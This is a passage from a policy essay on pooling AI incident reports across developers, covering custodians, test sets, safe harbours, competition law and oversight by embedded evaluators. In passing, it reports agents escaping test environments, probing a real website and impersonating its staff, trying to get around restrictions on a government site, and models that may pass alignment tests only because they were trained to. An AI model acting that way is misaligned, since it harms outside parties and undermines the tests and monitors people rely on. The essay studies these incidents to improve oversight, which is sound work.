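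This shows that direct competitors will give one outsider access to unreleased models and let it publish conclusions about all of them. It is weaker evidence that they will pool incidents. Only two of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue came privately from the companies, which shared them anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that the companies did not report or notice.

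A pool would also need to adapt METR's way of protecting secrets. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see what the model wrote, and staff refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda". That limits the damage from a leak or a careless remark. But if two teams see the same strange failure in different developers' transcripts, neither may know that the other has seen it. A pool would need at least a few analysts who could see both sets of transcripts.

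Redaction makes published findings harder to compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate concern, and arguably a safety concern too, but it leaves readers unable to check how METR weighed the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

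If four developers each removed different evidence from four such reports, nobody could compare them properly using the public versions, so the comparison has to happen before redaction. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A pool should make the same disclosures, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the published record for an absence of incidents.

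### What a common test set would add

If every developer ran the same tests with the same settings, an analyst could see which tasks each model failed, not only how often it failed overall. Two agents that each fail 2% of tasks might fail entirely different tasks or exactly the same ones. Only failures on the same tasks suggest a common cause, but the overall failure rate is 2% in both cases.

The tests would have to be large. With 1,000 runs each, it is hard to tell a model that misbehaves 2% of the time from one that misbehaves 3% of the time, because the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. With 5,000 runs each, the difference is about 3.2 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. Rarer failures need many more runs, or tests that deliberately create the conditions for them.

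The main risk is that the test questions leak into training data. Somebody may post them online, or a developer may collect them from its own logs when a tester sends them to its model. The model can then do well by remembering the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set, and some models did noticeably worse on the new ones, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. A leak would be worse in a test of conduct, since a model might learn to behave well only in the test scenario.

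A custodian could keep part of the test secret, write new versions regularly, and compare each model's results on old and new tasks. If a model escapes in 1% of runs on the old tasks and 10% on new ones of equal difficulty, the old tasks have probably leaked. However, developers can't point out a badly written task that they have never seen, and a developer that runs the test on its own computers will see the tasks anyway. The custodian could publish each set of tasks after retiring it, which would let outsiders check the old results.

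A common test set would also create new shared risks. If six developers improve their models until they pass the same test, all six may overlook whatever the test leaves out. And if one firm hosts the test for everyone, a single mistake in its network could let all their models out at once, as Irregular's did. Developers can avoid the second risk by sharing the test questions but running them on separate networks.

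## Who should hold the data and act on it

Comparable records are useful only if somebody collects them, and how candid developers are will depend on who does. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that a government body receiving AI safety information needs the security to protect it, the technical skill to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. They describe this combination as something new that governments will have to develop.

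The table compares four possible custodians by similar criteria. The ratings are rough judgments, and a good statute or contract could improve several of them.

| | Regulator | Public body without enforcement powers | Industry association | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EU AI Office | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Frontier Model Forum | METR |
| Power to compel data | Strong | None, unless a law adds it | Only what members agree to | Only what developers agree to |
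| Candour | Low, because a report can lead to a fine | High, if it may not pass reports to enforcers | High for outside threats, doubtful for members' own failures | High, while developers trust it |
| Technical skill | Hard to recruit on public pay | Same problem | Strong, because members can lend experts | Strong but small |
| Independence | From developers, yes; from politicians, less so | Same | Weak | Strong, if developers do not control its funding |
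| Security | Government systems, which attract spies | Same | Depends on a small staff | Depends on a small staff |

A regulator can ask several developers the same question and require them to answer. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October the EU's AI Office sent enforcement requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic over breaches by their agents. But a company that may be fined for its answer will have its lawyers draft a cautious one.

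A public body that cannot punish anyone, as NASA cannot punish pilots, should receive more reports. Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary US incident hub based on this principle, but it would probably be short of money. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that CAISI's predecessor had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related problem in a proposed federal framework that would have CAISI test models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. An understaffed custodian would likewise leave the three invented tickets in a queue.

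The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest, because its members already share some information and it plans to admit other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments. However, its members pay the staff who would have to tell them that their safeguards had failed. Outsiders would also struggle to check the Forum's work. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of how members implement and use the sharing agreement were unclear.

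METR has the best record of getting competing developers to share information, but it depends on their permission. A developer could end the arrangement after a damaging report, and METR could not compel a supplier such as Irregular to answer questions.

### Dividing the work

No candidate does well on every test, so it makes sense for one body to hold the data and another to enforce the rules. A non-profit or a public body without enforcement powers could receive and analyse the records, while a regulator compels developers to submit missing records and orders repairs. In aviation, MITRE and the FAA divide the work roughly this way.

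Gailmard and colleagues describe two precedents. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US military's research agency worked with Carnegie Mellon University to set up CERT/CC, which still coordinates responses to software flaws. In medicine, a partnership called RADAR has investigated suspected drug reactions since 1998. It found some reactions that clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed, and prompted changes to drug labels. The label changes are documented, but the evidence that RADAR was faster than the FDA comes largely from its own members.

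The regulator may ignore a problem that the analysts find, as the FAA ignored controllers' warnings about the helicopter route near Washington. US law partly guards against this by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each safety recommendation from the NTSB, and to explain any refusal. A similar rule could require an AI regulator to reply to the custodian, within days if the fault is urgent.

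CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a broader US system that would collect mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, and have an independent agency investigate significant incidents. Gailmard and colleagues also favour a mixture, but would at first require reports only of severe events. That is a reasonable way to begin if the custodian has few staff, but reporting of minor events, whose records are the most useful for finding common causes, would remain voluntary.

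Kolt and colleagues propose that only government should see details of how a developer builds its models. Information about incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but developers would receive it only if they contribute too. Developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

The reciprocity rule, which limits access to contributors, discourages free-riding, and the nuclear exchange has a similar rule. Applying it to urgent warnings would be a mistake, because if a faulty update affects a developer that has contributed nothing, withholding the warning would endanger the people its agents might harm. The custodian could share its analyses only with contributors and send warnings to everyone.

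The proposal also places lists of developers' software, hardware and cloud providers in the government-only category. That protects trade secrets, but other developers could not use the lists to discover a shared supplier. The government would have to look for shared suppliers itself or let the custodian do so.

### Whom does secrecy protect?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. Kolt and colleagues add that some developers might run less rigorous safety tests if they had to disclose the results. The best argument for confidentiality is that the public loses little when the confidential account would otherwise not exist. If an engineer writes a frank memo only because no plaintiff can obtain it, an injured person is no worse off than if the engineer had written nothing, and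 the memo may help prevent another injury.

That argument does not cover logs and other facts the developer would have recorded anyway. Keeping those secret can do harm, because a company whose computers an agent has entered may not know to secure them, and cannot sue a developer it has never heard of. In the 1990s, Ford and Firestone accumulated injury claims over failing tyres well before US safety regulators opened an investigation in 2000. Congress responded that year by requiring vehicle manufacturers to send regulators early warning data, and Gailmard and colleagues list the resulting system among those that give the public access.

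Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a different case for openness. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. A financial auditor can check accounts against established standards, but an AI custodian would often have to rely on judgment. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot challenge that judgment or use the evidence to develop better standards.

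Mandatory reporting has not yet made much information public either. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents breached.

The two sides are less far apart than they seem. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems and found that all of them give the public some access to data, including those that protect the people who report. A pool of AI incidents could give different groups different information:

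| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The custodian's analysts | Full records, with developers' names |
| Developers | Warnings, and findings without the source |
| Anyone an incident has harmed | What the agent did to them, when, and whose agent it was |
| The public | Numbers of incidents and faults, the main causes, and how many repairs are overdue |

The third row should not depend on the pool's confidentiality rules. The public row is the hardest to get right with six contributors, because the custodian would sometimes have to publish a finding from which readers could guess the developer. That risk is worth accepting when a danger is serious and nobody has fixed it.

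### When both parties published

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they probed for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory then directed them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data.

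Both organisations published reports on the same day in November, though no regulator had required them to. Trajectory disclosed its own lapses, such as a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testing firms should, at a minimum, get consent from anyone the test may affect, monitor the test as it runs, and report fully afterwards.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks the two organisations stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. He compares their reports to the private safety work of Lloyd's Register in shipping and Underwriters Laboratories in electrical goods, which came before government regulation. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

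The mechanism works, but only if the victim notices the incident. Epoch could describe what the agents did to its site, but the two companies Anthropic first reached after the Irregular break-ins had detected nothing, so they could not have disputed anyone's account. Neely also says the reports have done more for testing standards than any AI bill, which is premature without evidence that other testers have adopted Epoch's proposals.

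The two reports describe a testing firm besides Irregular whose agents reached a real website, though the cause was different. Neither Epoch nor Trajectory trains frontier models, so a pool limited to developers might not have received a report of the incident.

### A safe harbour that lapses for concealment

A safe harbour waives some penalties for companies that report. Gailmard and colleagues would grant one only to companies that report promptly and openly, and would exclude wilful negligence and misconduct. The terms matter because a generous waiver can leave victims to bear the losses.

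Suppose an incident would cost a developer $10 million in compensation and a $100 million fine, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else will discover it. (These figures are invented.)

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $110 million | $22 million |
| Fine waived, compensation still due | $10 million | $22 million |
| Both waived | Nothing | $22 million |

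Without a safe harbour, staying silent about an incident costs a developer much less than reporting it. Waiving the fine for developers that report is enough to make reporting cheaper, so victims can still be compensated. But if the chance of discovery is only 5%, silence costs $5.5 million on average and is again cheaper than reporting. Tripling the fine for concealment raises that average to $15.5 million, which restores the incentive to report. A safe harbour therefore needs both a penalty for hiding incidents and an independent way of finding them.

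US environmental law has for decades offered a safe harbour to companies that report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. Kolt and colleagues suggest environmental and financial safe harbours as models for AI, together with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

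AI developers have nothing as complete. The president's December memo is temporary and covers only cyber threats, and GovAI's proposal is for a pilot. A pilot seems wise, since nobody knows how much of developers' silence comes from fear of regulators rather than of customers or courts. The Institute for Security and Technology would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, because that liability strengthens the other rules. Waiving fines but preserving compensation would be compatible with its position.

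### What competition law allows

Companies that know each other's prices or plans can avoid competing without agreeing to do so. Competition authorities therefore distrust information exchanges between rivals, especially in markets with few firms. In the 1990s the European Commission and EU courts condemned an exchange among tractor makers in the UK. The exchange covered past sales rather than prices, but a few firms dominated the market and each could follow its rivals' sales in detail.

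US courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against the harm to competition, unless the exchange is part of something plainly illegal such as price-fixing. They consider how few firms there are, how recent and detailed the data are, and whether anyone can tell which firm supplied them. Until they withdrew it in 2023, US authorities had a rule of thumb that was written for health care but widely used elsewhere. An exchange was normally safe if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five firms, with none supplying more than 25%. A pool of six developers would have narrowly met the five-firm condition, but would have failed the 25% condition whenever one developer ran most of the agents.

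Incident data are generally safer to exchange than sales data. Knowing why an agent left its test environment does not help a rival set prices. But a pool also needs some more sensitive records. A monthly count of agent runs shows how quickly a developer's business is growing, and tests of an unreleased model show what the developer may soon launch. The custodian can receive these records but circulate only older, combined figures.

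Developers also have to be careful about agreeing on a response to a warning. If all six agreed to stop using a supplier, the supplier could call it an illegal boycott, and an agreement to delay new models could count as restricting output. The custodian should send each developer the facts and let it decide separately what to do. If a regulator wants them to act together, it can order them to.

Neither the US nor the EU appears to have a general antitrust exemption for sharing AI safety data. The closest US provision is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat indicators for security purposes. Like the Act's other protections, this exemption would leave out much of an AI pool's data and could soon expire. Developers can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan to pool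 data. This is slower than an exemption, but it would let them start without waiting for Congress.

### From a signal to a repair

If the custodian notices that the three invented tickets share a supplier and an update, four things should follow.

1. **A warning.** The custodian tells every developer, and the supplier, which product to check and for what. It does not wait to establish the cause. At this stage it might be wrong, so the warning should say how strong the evidence is.
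2. **An investigation.** People who work for neither the developers nor the supplier examine the logs, rerun the agents with and without the update, and determine what went wrong.
3. **A deadline.** The supplier and each affected developer get a date by which to fix the fault or switch off whatever depends on it.
4. **A check.** Somebody other than the company that made the repair tests whether it worked.

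GovAI's proposals cover much of the last three, though they call for independent investigations only of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

A threshold based on seriousness would miss the invented tickets, because none of the three events is serious by itself. An investigator should also be able to open a case when several minor events share a supplier or component.

Deadlines need some consequence, even if the custodian cannot issue fines. CERT/CC has a longstanding policy of publishing a software flaw 45 days after first telling the maker, whether or not a fix exists. The threat of publication encourages the maker to hurry. A custodian could do the same for a misconfigured network, which takes hours to repair. A weakness in a model may take months of retraining to fix, and publishing the details would help attackers in the meantime. In that case, the custodian could publish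 only that a repair is overdue, and the regulator could restrict the model's use.

If a fault affected one run in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 clean runs to be fairly confident that a repair had worked. They can reach a conclusion sooner by recreating the conditions that triggered the fault.

### When everyone installs the same repair

A pool can cause the correlated failures it is meant to detect if it leads developers to adopt the same defences. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because so many organisations used the same software. The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop, host and distribute safety tools, so AI developers may also come to share more of their defences.

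Suppose each of six developers has its own monitor, and each monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing a new kind of attack. Suppose also that a shared monitor would miss only 5%.

| Arrangement | Average number of developers exposed | Chance that all six are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own monitor | 0.6 | 1 in a million |
| All replace it with the shared monitor | 0.3 | 5% |
| All use both | 0.03 | 1 in 20 million |

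Replacing the developers' own monitors with a shared one halves the average number of exposed developers but makes a failure at all six far more likely. Adding the shared monitor to the existing ones improves both figures. The developers' monitors are not really independent because their models make similar mistakes, so diversity helps less than the table shows. The ranking is still a good reason to use shared tools in addition to existing monitors, not in place of them.

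The custodian can reduce the risk further by sharing the finding and a test for the weakness, and letting each developer write its own repair. If a common repair is unavoidable, developers can install it at different times, unless attackers are already exploiting the weakness. This objection limits how a pool should respond to a signal, but it is only a weak argument against looking for one.

### Why not inspect the developers directly?

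There are about six frontier developers, so a government could send inspectors to each. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about testing models. It thinks that at the current scale of roughly five developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a private industry that would have to start from nothing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for legislation, one of which is to have "embedded evaluators" work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed earlier in the autumn to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have this access at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto what they publish, according to *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026).

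An embedded evaluator can see things that no developer would put in a report. At developer B, an evaluator could ask why the log has an eleven-minute gap and whether anyone had checked the disk. METR has also shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as last year, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (covered in ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). But Anthropic's redactions to that assessment showed that evidence can remain private even when a developer gives up its veto.

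Evaluators inspecting each developer would still need to pool their findings, because an evaluator at B would not know about A's stray web page or C's puzzled email. If one organisation had teams at every developer and let a few people see all their findings, it would in effect be running a pool, with better access than a custodian that waits for reports. Six evaluators at each of six developers would be only 36 people. They could not read hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they could run the same search at every company and check that it covered everything.

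Embedding evaluators at developers is probably the best way to begin, since it avoids moving the most sensitive records and does not depend on developers recognising what is worth reporting. But the evaluators would not have access to testing firms or cloud companies without separate agreements, and they may become too sympathetic to colleagues they see every day. Inspectors can also identify problems without fixing them, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

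Other proposals would require less access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes minimum federal safety standards, independent checks on compliance and "federal visibility" into frontier development. Either could supply material for a pool if the reviewers asked the same questions at each company.

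Whether Congress will require any of this is uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A requirement would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, because Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for AI legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

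### Developers outside the scheme

A US pool would not automatically include Chinese developers, who would have little reason to join one that sends reports to the National Security Agency. American developers would have similar doubts about sharing unfixed weaknesses with Chinese companies. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws in them to the government within two days.

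Governments can still exchange less sensitive information. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline suits emergencies, such as an escaped agent spreading across borders, but it would not reveal a pattern among minor events. To find such patterns, national custodians could exchange short notices that list a faulty product, its version and the dates, without transcripts or developers' names. Developers in both countries use some of the same open-source software, so both sides would benefit from knowing that a version was faulty. American and European custodians could exchange more if each protected the other's records from disclosure.

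Outsiders can observe some incidents without any developer's help. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes cases of agent activity on the public internet. In October a volunteer's post described Chinese models from MiniMax and the GLM series, along with xAI's Grok, trying to get around restrictions on a US government website during benchmark runs. The post did not establish that any of them had succeeded. Another post described unusual searches of newspaper archives, possibly by an agent, but could not identify the model or who was running it. Such evidence can show that models from several developers do the same thing, but it seldom shows why.

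A custodian doesn't need a developer's permission to download an open-weight model and run the same tests it gives to contributors. If a weakness appears in both an American model and a Chinese one, the custodian can warn everyone who uses either. It cannot test a closed model this way if the developer refuses to take part, so it would depend on that developer's customers and victims to report failures.
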